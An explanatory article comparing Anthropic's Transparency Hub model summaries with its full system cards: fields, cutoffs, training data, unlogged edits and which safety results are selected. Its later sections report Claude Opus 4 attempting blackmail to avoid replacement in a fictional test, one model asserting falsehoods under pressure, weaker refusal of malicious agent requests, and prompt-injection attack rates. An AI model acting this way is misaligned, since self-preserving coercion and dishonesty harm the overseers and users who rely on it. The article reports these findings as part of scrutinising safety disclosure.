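# Anthropic's Transparency Hub model reports: what they disclose about each Claude model and what they leave out

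## What the model reports are and why Anthropic publishes them

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. The Transparency Hub, a section of its website, describes how the company tests its models, enforces its rules and handles legal requests. The hub's Model Report page summarizes the Claude models in separate entries. Each entry condenses the model's system card, a much longer document about its testing, capabilities and risks that Anthropic publishes when it releases the model.

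Each model has a table whose fields give basic facts such as the release date, the kinds of input the model accepts and a short account of the training data. A few safety results follow in prose, sometimes with a chart. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper and faster model from September 2026, is typical of the recent ones. It covers political even-handedness, honesty and the tests that bear on catastrophic risk. To test even-handedness, Anthropic gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposite sides, and another Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally good. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% with no added instructions, compared with 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. The entry describes the test and its result only in outline, and the details are in the system card.

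Anthropic (2026) introduces the page by saying that it has "distilled comprehensive technical assessments into accessible highlights", and the newer entries seem to be written for lay readers. They explain what an API is (the service through which developers build Claude into their own products), what a system prompt is (the standing instructions a product gives the model) and what it means for a model to hallucinate.

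### Origin and early use

Anthropic announced the hub on 27 February 2025, three days after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists the announcement without a date, so the date given here comes from Plushcap, an index of company blog posts. It matches the date on an archived hub page where Anthropic (2025) published its first enforcement figures, including 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. The hub has continued to publish enforcement figures alongside the Model Report, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026.

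AI developers had signed up to several voluntary commitments and transparency initiatives, each with its own documentation requirements. According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, Anthropic said it built the hub to meet these requirements with one framework that users, policymakers and other interested parties could consult. C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches Transparency Hub for AI Safety*, a retelling of the same post, lists six subjects that the hub initially covered, beginning with how Anthropic tests its models for safety. Neither account mentions summaries of individual models, so it is unclear whether the hub included the Model Report at launch.

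It was certainly there by April. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under the name of the Hiroshima AI Process, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, publishes companies' voluntary reports on how they follow it. The OECD's site dates Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) to 15 April 2025. In 36 of its 39 answers, Anthropic sends the reader to some part of the hub. Three of those answers name the Model Report:

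- On data quality and harmful bias, Anthropic cites it for the latest information on training data and the results of bias evaluations.
- On intellectual property, Anthropic cites it together with the training-data section of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card.
- On the sources of training data, including the work of people who label data, Anthropic cites it alone.

A PDF of the filing from Anthropic (2025), dated later, on 22 April, links to the Model Report's own web address.

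So from early on, the page both explained models to ordinary readers and gave Anthropic an answer to cite whenever an outside body asked about training data or bias. Anthropic can update that one page instead of revising every form that cites it. In the same filing, the company wrote that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release and updates the hub accordingly.

This is a drawback for readers of the filing, because the answer depends on what the page contains on the day they look, and the page can have little on exactly the points in question. The current entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model when Anthropic filed, contains no bias test. Only the entries for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 report one, and both tests concern political even-handedness. The 3.7 Sonnet entry comes closest to addressing intellectual property in a sentence about robots.txt,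 the file in which website owners indicate whether automated crawlers may collect their pages, and no later entry repeats that sentence.

### The documents around the Model Report

The entries rely on other Anthropic documents and are hard to follow without knowing how these differ. Anthropic names the intended readers of only some of them, so the third column below is partly inferred from what each document contains.

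| Document | What it is | Main readers | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report entry | Short summary of one model or one jointly released pair | General public; bodies that ask Anthropic for documentation | Usually one per model |
| System card | Full account of a model's testing, capabilities and risks | Researchers, outside evaluators, policymakers | With each model release |
| Risk Report | Assessment of the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and of whether to go on developing and deploying them | Anthropic's board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, external reviewers, the public | Every three to six months |
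| Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | Voluntary policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks | Anthropic's staff; other developers, as a model to copy | First version September 2023; revisions since, including one in February 2026 |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | Account of how Anthropic meets legal requirements on frontier AI | Regulators | First published December 2025 |
| Usage Policy | Rules on what people may and may not do with Claude | Users and developers | Standing document with regular updates |

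The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect members of its board. Anthropic also publishes a yearly report on its progress toward its charter, but the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers the company as a whole and has little bearing on individual models.

The RSP is a voluntary policy, while the Frontier Compliance Framework exists because of a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published the framework shortly before that date and explained it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The two documents cover overlapping but different subjects. For instance, the framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the RSP's current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned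 AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The Model Report follows the RSP. Fourteen of its 19 entries have a section on RSP evaluations, and none mentions the Frontier Compliance Framework.

The hub's page about voluntary commitments lists Anthropic's public reporting on AI systems but leaves out the Model Report (Anthropic, 2026). The version of 23 July 2026 has seven items: system cards, Risk Reports, the RSP together with the Frontier Compliance Framework, research, the Usage Policy, user guides and a policy for third-party software connections. By itself, the omission is weak evidence of how Anthropic ranks the Model Report, since a page on the hub has little need to list another part of the same hub.

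Anthropic appears to regard the system card as the disclosure and the Model Report entry as a guide to it, so the card takes precedence where the two disagree. Almost every entry refers the reader to the system card for the complete results. An earlier policy proposal, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, argued for writing the disclosure of system cards and safety frameworks into law so that developers could not later withdraw what they now publish voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a standalone account of Claude's misbehavior during testing and internal use, and presented it as an addition to two regular publications, the system cards and the Risk Reports.

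### ASL, CB-1, CB-2 and "autonomy threat model 1"

Most entries use the vocabulary of the RSP to state the terms on which Anthropic released the model. That vocabulary changed in the spring of 2026.

Each entry up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, in February 2026, assigns its model an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of security measures and safeguards against misuse that becomes stricter at each level. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 and, in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first model to get it. A model requires ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic can also apply ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that a model has this ability. In the entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company writes that it did so because it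 had not determined whether the model passed the threshold and could not clearly rule this out.

From April 2026 the entries use capability thresholds instead, defined most fully in the entry for Claude Opus 4.7. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help a person with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2, the higher threshold, covers models that could help a team with expert backing and moderate resources cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Later entries describe the difference more briefly, as one between known and new weapons. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the April wording of CB-2 may no longer be exact. Anthropic treats all its recent models as meeting CB-1 and none as meeting CB-2.

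ASL terms describe a model's safeguards, and newer terms such as CB-1 describe its abilities. Some entries confuse the two. Older entries said that Anthropic had decided to deploy a model "under the ASL-3 Standard". Several entries from 2026 reuse that sentence but replace the safeguards with abilities, saying that Anthropic deployed the model "under CB-1 capabilities and autonomy threat model 1". The entry for Claude Opus 5.5 is clearer. It says that Anthropic deployed the model with ASL-3 protections and treats it as having CB-1 capabilities.

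"Autonomy threat model 1" is the most opaque of these terms. The August Risk Report titles it "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and covers it in more than sixty pages. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. If such a system could also pursue goals on its own and hide what it was doing, even moderately well, it might irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Only the Opus 4.7 entry defines the term. The Sonnet 5.5 entry says the threat model "is applicable" to Sonnet 5.5 without explaining the phrase.

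"Applicable" means that the model is capable and widely used enough for Anthropic to have to assess this risk. Recent entries rate the risk itself separately, as "alignment risk". Anthropic applied the threat model to Opus 4.7, for example, and also judged that model's alignment broadly unconcerning. It rates the risk for Sonnet 5.5 as low. Its rating for this kind of risk was "very low" until August 2026, and it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

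### Which models have entries

The copy of the Model Report stored on 30 November 2026 is dated 2 October 2026. It has 19 entries covering 20 models, because Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 share one. The earliest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The report keeps entries for the retired models 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with a note that they are no longer available. It also has an entry for Claude Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic gave that model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, and entries for its successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

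Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.1 only two sentences, which describe it as an incremental improvement on Opus 4 and direct the reader to the Opus 4 entry or to an addendum to the system card. The page reports Opus 4.1's performance only in the entries for other models, as a point of comparison. For example, the Opus 4.5 entry records that Opus 4.1 refused 66.96% of harmful requests in a test of computer use, compared with 88.39% for Opus 4.5. The page also omits the Claude Gov models, which Anthropic announced in 2025 for US national security customers, and models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released. The Risk Report does discuss unreleased models.

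The most consequential gap is at the top of the range, where Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 still had no entries three weeks after their release on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model in two configurations. Fable, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone, and approved organizations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic already had material for an entry, since its *Claude Fable 5.2* page refers readers to a system card for the pair. Three weeks is also slow for this page. Claude Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026 and is on a page dated 2 October, so if that date is right, its entry went up within a day or two of release.

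The delay matters more because Anthropic seems to write an entry once and then mostly leave it alone. It still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as "our new hybrid reasoning large language model", four Opus releases later. It also describes both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in their respective entries, as its most capable general release to date. By 30 November, Anthropic's *Announcements* page described Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the company's most capable models for daunting technical work, but a visitor who relied on the Model Report would not have known that either existed.

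## What each entry discloses, and how the fields have changed

The Model Report of 3 June 2025 contains the summary table for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The version of 2 October 2026 contains that table and 18 others. Comparing the two versions shows how Anthropic edited one entry, and comparing the entries in the newer version shows how recent ones differ from older ones. Neither comparison can show why the text changed, or whether Anthropic's training methods changed with it.

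### The twelve fields

The June 2025 table had twelve fields, and three of them contained only a link. "Benchmarked Capabilities" linked to the launch announcement, "Acceptable Uses" to the Usage Policy and "Software Integration Guidance" to the developer documentation. Another eight had content of their own, though sometimes little. The last field, on testing, gave the terms of release and introduced the safety results.

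Anthropic has since improved the benchmark link. Until October 2025, it led to an announcement or product page, which also marketed the model. Since Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic has linked to the system card's numbered section on capabilities. The tables still contain no scores.

The link on acceptable uses is less helpful. Someone who wants to know whether they may use Claude to screen job applicants, for example, has to open the Usage Policy and search it. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic listed prohibited uses in the text. A link does have the advantage of always leading to the current rules, but it leaves no record in the entry of the rules that applied when the model came out. Only the three restricted models have anything more in this field:

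- Mythos Preview is for selected partners, and only for defensive cybersecurity.
- Mythos 5 is for selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity and biology.
- Mythos 5.1 is available only through Anthropic's trusted access programs and Claude Security.

The model description is a sentence or two of general praise, and this is truer now than in 2025. In the Claude 4 entry, Anthropic at least told readers that Opus 4 was generally stronger than Sonnet 4. In the Opus 5.5 entry, Anthropic only calls it the new leading model and reports that early testers saw large jumps in performance. The release date includes only the month and year.

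"Modalities" are the kinds of input and output a model handles. All the models accept text and images. Most entries from Claude 4 to Sonnet 5 also list audio output through text-to-speech, but no entry has listed it since Opus 5. This field seems to describe the product as much as the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, yet Anthropic lists audio output for Fable 5 and writes that Mythos 5 "can only output text". Presumably the speech comes from the apps in which people use Fable 5.

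The field on software and hardware names the cloud providers Anthropic used and the programming frameworks PyTorch, JAX and Triton. It has never included the number or type of chips, the amount of computation or the energy used. The wording stayed the same from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 5, with Amazon and Google as the cloud providers. Anthropic added Microsoft in the entry for Opus 5, the last to have the field.

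The field on model architecture outlines how a model was trained. It omits the architecture itself, such as the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and how they fit together. In pretraining, a model learns language from a very large body of data, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic used to name some of its post-training techniques. For Claude 4, it listed human feedback, the training of selected character traits, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, some drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Sonnet 4.6 entry still mentioned reinforcement from AI feedback in February 2026. Since April 2026, the entries have given only the aim of post-training, which is to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution.

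### From twelve fields to eight

The entry for Opus 5, from July 2026, has all twelve fields. Starting with Fable 5.1 in September, new entries have only eight. The table below shows the four missing fields, along with three earlier entries that lacked some of them. Every other entry before September has all twelve.

| Field | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Fable 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) | Fable 5.1 and later (from September 2026) |
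|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access surfaces (apps and cloud services that offer the model) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Software integration guidance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowledge cutoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software and hardware | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Total fields in the entry | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were not on general sale, so it makes sense that their entries omit the usual list of places to get them. The hardware field missing from the two June entries could be an oversight, since Sonnet 5 came out the same month and its entry has it. The September change looks deliberate because the same four fields are missing from five entries in a row, but Anthropic gives no reason for it on the page.

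One possible reason is that the developer documentation already contains much of the same information. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a page in that documentation, lists the platforms that offer the model, its knowledge and training data cutoffs, and its exact release date, 24 July 2026. So readers lose little without the access surfaces field, and even less without a field that only ever contained a link. But the documentation page has no equivalent of the software and hardware field.

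The loss of the knowledge cutoff matters most to ordinary users. In both October and November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* referred developers to the Transparency Hub for "the reliable-knowledge and training-data cutoffs behind each model", but the hub has no cutoff for any of the four current models. The entries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 lack the field, and Fable 5.2 has no entry. The November version's comparison table shows June 2026 for all four, apparently as their knowledge cutoff. The documentation's separate pages for each model are a better place to look than the hub, if they all follow the pattern of the Opus 5 page.

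### The knowledge cutoff for Claude 4

In June 2025, Anthropic listed March 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and said their knowledge was most extensive and reliable up to that month. The current entry lists March 2025 as the training data cutoff and January 2025 as the cutoff for reliable knowledge.

The June version gave a correct date but mislabeled it. In July 2025, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gave March 2025 as the end of the two models' training data. By September, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed the same month as their training data cutoff. A footnote there also distinguished Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data cutoff, November 2024, from the end of its reliable knowledge, October 2024.

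The gap can be much wider than that. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, a documentation page from October 2025, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its example. Anthropic trained the model on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025, six months earlier. The Sonnet 4.5 entry on the hub lists the same dates, with January in the knowledge cutoff field and July in the training data field.

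A likely cause of such gaps is that people keep writing about events long after they happen, so training data contains relatively little about the last few months it covers. Going by the original entry, someone who asked Claude Opus 4 about a law passed in February 2025 could expect a dependable answer. The corrected entry puts February past the reliable date, so the model might know the law only from a few early reports and get its final terms wrong. It would then be sensible to have Claude search the web or to check the answer elsewhere.

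The training data cutoff is more useful to researchers. If they test a model on questions that were public before that date, the model may have seen the answers during training. Someone who thought Sonnet 4.5's training data ended in January 2025 could wrongly conclude that the model couldn't have seen a test published that April.

Anthropic corrected the Claude 4 entry, but other entries still conflict with its pages elsewhere. The comparison below also uses two later Anthropic pages: the April 2026 version of *Models overview* and the May 2026 version of the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, which gives one date per model.

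| Model | Model Report entry, October 2026 | Developer documentation | Help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Knowledge January 2025; data July 2025 | Knowledge January 2025; data July 2025 | Data July 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Knowledge February 2025; data February 2025 | Knowledge February 2025; data July 2025 | Data July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Knowledge May 2025; data May 2025 | Knowledge August 2025; data January 2026 | Data August 2025 |
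| Claude Opus 5 | Knowledge May 2026; no data date | Knowledge May 2026; data May 2026 | Not listed in May 2026 |

For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic seems to have made the Claude 4 mistake in reverse and reused the knowledge cutoff as the end of the training data. The dates for Sonnet 4.6 are more confused, with possible end dates for its training data ranging from May 2025 to January 2026. The help page also lists August 2025 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the hub lists May 2025 for both. The developer documentation is probably the safest guide, because it lists the knowledge cutoff and the end of the training data separately.

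### What the entries disclose about training data

The training data field has changed more than any other, above all on whether Anthropic trains on its users' data. The wording has gone through five stages:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025):** Anthropic did not train the model on any prompts or outputs from users or customers.
- **Claude 4 to Sonnet 4.6 (May 2025 to February 2026):** The data included material from users who had opted in.
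- **Mythos Preview to Sonnet 5 (April to June 2026):** The field does not mention user data.
- **Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (July to September 2026):** The list of sources includes "user data", with no qualification.
- **Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (September and October 2026):** The user data comes from feedback and bug reports, or from users who explicitly permitted its use. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic writes only that the mix "may" include such data.

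Only the first of these changes is a stated change in practice: Anthropic wrote that it had not used such data for 3.7 Sonnet but had for Claude 4. The later changes are harder to interpret. The Opus 4.7 entry lists "public and private datasets", which may or may not include data from consenting users, so readers cannot tell from the entry whether their conversations helped to train the model. The "user data" listed for Opus 5 might mean only data that users had agreed to share, as the wording for Sonnet 5.5 suggests, but the Opus 5 entry does not include that condition.

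Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for that model and Mythos 5, opens its section on training data with the same list of sources as the hub's spring 2026 wording. The hub's wording therefore does not seem to be shortened from a fuller passage.

The field gave a date for the training data from Claude 4 to Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic dropped the date in April 2026. The knowledge cutoff is gone too, so the five newest entries don't show how recent a model's information is. The April rewrite also removed any mention of data-labeling services and paid contractors. Anthropic's G7 filing cites only the Model Report on that subject, but the entries for models since April 2026 don't cover it.

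In the rewrite, Anthropic mentions synthetic data generated by other models, where it used to refer to data it had generated internally. It also adds some of its cleaning methods, including removing duplicates and using classifiers to sort the material.

Anthropic dropped the sentence about robots.txt from hub entries after 3.7 Sonnet, but the Claude 4 system card still covers the subject. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an assessment by the Stanford research center CRFM, quotes a passage from the card in which Anthropic describes its crawler and how it handles robots.txt instructions.

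Anthropic also describes Opus 5's training data in a separate document, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 23 July 2026. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish such summaries on an official template. Anthropic does not mention this summary in the Opus 5 entry.

### Edits without a change log

The Model Report has one date for the whole page and no change log. Two of the twelve rows in the Claude 4 table differ between June 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic changed the knowledge cutoff and replaced the list of access surfaces with a notice that the models are retired, but the page marks neither edit. Anyone who had noted the cutoff as March 2025 would have to reread the entry to learn that this was wrong, and would need an archived copy to show that the entry had changed.

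Anthropic records changes to its system cards more carefully. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 begins with a dated list of changes, one of which corrects a statement about training data. Anthropic had reported training the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, but it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test questions. It added that the scores in the card came from a separate set on which it had not trained. Anthropic also records much smaller corrections. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the change log of 3 June 2026 lists the replacement of one phrase about a token limit in section 8.11.3. By that standard, the two-month change to Claude 4's knowledge cutoff deserved a note.

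The hub drew criticism for an unannounced edit soon after it launched. In July 2023, Anthropic and other AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments proposed by the Biden administration, including security tests of AI systems before release. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the company had deleted these commitments from its website. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reported that the deletions were on the Transparency Hub, and that the deleted text covered research on bias and discrimination and the sharing of information about AI risks with governments and other companies.

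Both reports rely on an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, and neither mentions the Model Report. According to People of Color in Tech, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments. If so, Anthropic had changed the page but not its policy, and the public learned this only because an outside group noticed the missing text.

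## How the safety summaries compare with the full system cards

The safety summaries are the longest part of an entry, but Anthropic has to leave out nearly everything in the system card. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, while the two entries take a few minutes to read.

An omission therefore proves little by itself. A fairer test is whether someone who read only the entry would form a false belief about the model or miss something Anthropic thought important. The executive summaries at the front of recent system cards help show what Anthropic thought important. The one for Fable 5.1 is only four pages long, so Anthropic presumably considered everything in it a main finding.

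### The verdict on each model

Until early 2026, the testing field gave a model's terms of release as an AI Safety Level (ASL), which helped readers compare models. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 because it was weaker on most tests than the ASL-3 models.

CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, replaced the ASL as the headline in April 2026. It is less informative because every model since then falls into the same class. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are both CB-1 models, but only Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also restrict some legitimate biology research. This difference appears only at the end of each entry.

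Anthropic's description of the remaining risk from such weapons has changed too. In the Opus 4.7 entry, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. In the entries for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the risk is "low but not negligible", and the three entries for the 5.5 models have no such estimate. Anthropic explains in several entries why it raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, but it doesn't explain this change. It may have revised its estimate or only its wording.

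### Which results Anthropic selects

The summaries follow no fixed list of subjects, as the entries since April 2026 show.

| Entry | Main subjects of the safety summaries | Separate RSP section |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Cybersecurity | No |
| Opus 4.7 | Harmful requests in long conversations; destructive actions under time pressure | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Political even-handedness; hidden instructions; honesty about coding work | No |
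| Fable 5 | Cybersecurity safeguards | No |
| Mythos 5 | Harmful requests; influence campaigns | No |
| Sonnet 5 | User wellbeing; elections; character traits | Yes |
| Opus 5 | User wellbeing; hidden instructions; alignment | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | Suicide and self-harm; attacks on computer use; honesty | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Cybersecurity; protein design | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Disordered eating; respect for sandbox boundaries | Yes |
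| Sonnet 5.5 | Political even-handedness; honesty | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Elections; safety when acting as an agent | Yes |

Some of these choices fit the model. Mythos Preview went only to partners working on cyber defense, and Anthropic explains in the entry that tests of ordinary conversation matter less for it. Haiku 5.5 is meant for high-volume work such as operating a browser, so it makes sense to cover its safety as an agent. It is harder to see why disordered eating takes up so much of the entry for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic promotes for complex work.

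The missing RSP sections are a more serious gap. The omission matters little for Mythos 5.1, because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, whose entry covers both. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share a model, but neither entry has an RSP section, even though this was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the Fable 5 entry, Anthropic writes that the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves", without naming the thresholds. The Opus 4.8 entry also has no RSP section, although Anthropic put the RSP evaluations first in the system card's executive summary.

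Cybersecurity risk has also become harder to follow in the entries. Until Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most entries assessed it alongside the other catastrophic risks. The Opus 5.5 entry does not assess it. According to the system card, Opus 5.5 equals or outperforms Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test reported there, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.1 partly because of its cybersecurity abilities. Anyone can use Opus 5.5, though Anthropic has set its safeguards to err on the side of blocking. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes that model as the first Sonnet to launch with cybersecurity safeguards, because its abilities are comparable to those of Opus 5. The Sonnet 5.5 entry does not explain why the model might block a security professional's requests.

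The entries omit findings on model welfare, which concern whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally and how it seems to regard its own situation. Anthropic has published such findings in system cards since the Claude 4 card in May 2025, and its Fable 5.1 card has 27 pages on them. In that card, Anthropic found that the model viewed its circumstances mildly positively. The model's most frequent concern was that its own reports might be unreliable, since training could have taught it to answer positively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the next card's welfare assessment. The omission is at least consistent with Anthropic's description of the Model Report as covering capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards.

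### Why models cannot be compared across entries

Anthropic often measures the same risk differently from one entry to the next. Take prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. These are some of the results in the Anthropic entries:

| Entry | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% of attacks blocked | With safety systems |
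| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.6% to 99.4% of attacks prevented | Three settings, with detection systems |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4% of attacks successful | Browser extension, with new safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% of attacks successful | One-week public contest, without product safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts | Shared industry benchmark, without added safeguards |

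Claude has very likely become more resistant, but by how much is unclear from these figures. Opus 5 looks worse than Opus 4.8 in the table only because an attacker gets 15 attempts against it. On the same test, Opus 5 did better, at 2.0% against 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The same model can have different scores in different entries. Haiku 4.5 refused 69.4% of malicious coding requests without added protections according to its own entry, but 66.6% according to the Haiku 5.5 entry. Anthropic may have changed the requests or the grading in the intervening year.

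Opus 4.5 refused 88.39% of harmful tasks that involved operating a computer and Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%, but the entries don't establish that the two models took the same test. The tests may have been the same, since both entries describe the same three areas of misuse, and 88.39% is 99 out of 112, the number of tasks in the newer test. If so, the Opus models have become less likely to refuse such tasks. Without confirmation, the only safe comparisons are those that Anthropic makes within one entry.

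### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In the Claude 4 entry, Anthropic writes that Opus 4 made inappropriate attempts to preserve itself in extreme tests when it believed it might be "deleted". Anthropic adds that these attempts were "rare, difficult to trigger", and that the model was open about what it was doing.

The best-known example in the Anthropic system card is a blackmail test. Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and designed the scenario to leave it with essentially two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable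 and as sharing its values. It also attempted blackmail more often than earlier models.

"Rare" and 84% can both be true, because 84% is the rate within one artificial scenario and "rare" describes extreme behavior across all of Anthropic's testing. Anthropic also found that Opus 4 preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision-makers by email, when the scenario allowed them. Someone who read only the entry would therefore have a roughly accurate view of how Opus 4 behaved in ordinary use.

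Readers of the entry would still miss the more important half of the finding, which is that a more capable model had become more likely to take these extreme actions. Both the card and the entry describe the actions as rare and hard to elicit, but only the card adds that they were more common than in earlier models. The entry also doesn't mention blackmail.

Anthropic was more open elsewhere in the same entry. It reported that early versions of Opus 4 sometimes agreed to help plan terrorist attacks. It also described a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had access to the model without its safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

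### Claude Opus 5.5 and malicious requests

The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports two unfavorable findings about misuse. As a coding or computer-use agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. In longer conversations, it handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5 did, though it handled those about biological weapons better.

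Neither finding is in the Opus 5.5 entry. Part of the evidence appears in the entry for Haiku 5.5, which came out the following month and uses Opus 5.5 as a comparison. One test used 61 harmful coding requests, each run ten times, and the other used 112 harmful tasks on a computer.

| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
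| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |

Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the 610 coding attempts, which means it failed to refuse about 116, compared with about 70 for Mythos 5.1. Haiku 4.5 did much worse than either, so "lowest" in the card must refer only to the models Anthropic compared there.

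These rates also probably understate how safe the finished product is, because Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards it adds in its products. In its October 2025 tests, such safeguards raised Haiku 4.5's refusals of malicious coding requests from 69.4% to 99.2%. On the positive side, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the card's comparison.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have chosen the entry's contents simply to flatter the model. The entry also leaves out one of the best results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. And the section on disordered eating discloses that when users shared pictures of their bodies, Opus 5.5 sometimes commented on whether their waists were slim enough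 for modeling.

Still, a company deciding whether to build an agent on Opus 5.5 would want to know about the refusals, and it would learn about them only by opening the system card or happening to read the entry for a smaller model.

### Findings that lose a qualification

The entry for Fable 5.1 is more misleading than the one for Opus 5.5 because it gives a wrong impression of a subject it covers. Anthropic writes that its automated audit found the model "somewhat more honest" than earlier models and less prone to hallucination. But in the system card's executive summary, Anthropic describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert something it knew was false when its instructions asked for this and it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions, it gave more right answers than Mythos 5 but also more wrong ones.

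The entry's statement may accurately describe the audit, which mostly found improvements in honesty. But a reader who wanted to know whether Fable 5.1 is honest would see only the favorable evidence.

Anthropic has handled honesty under pressure differently in other entries. It uses MASK, a public test of whether a model will say things it doesn't believe when pushed to. Anthropic reported in Sonnet 5's entry that the model lied in 3.1% of cases, the lowest rate of the models compared. It also reported that Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5. Anthropic therefore discloses some bad results on this subject, but readers can't rely on it to do so every time.

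In a smaller change, the Sonnet 5 entry gives the model's alignment risk only as "very low". In the system card, Anthropic rated it very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

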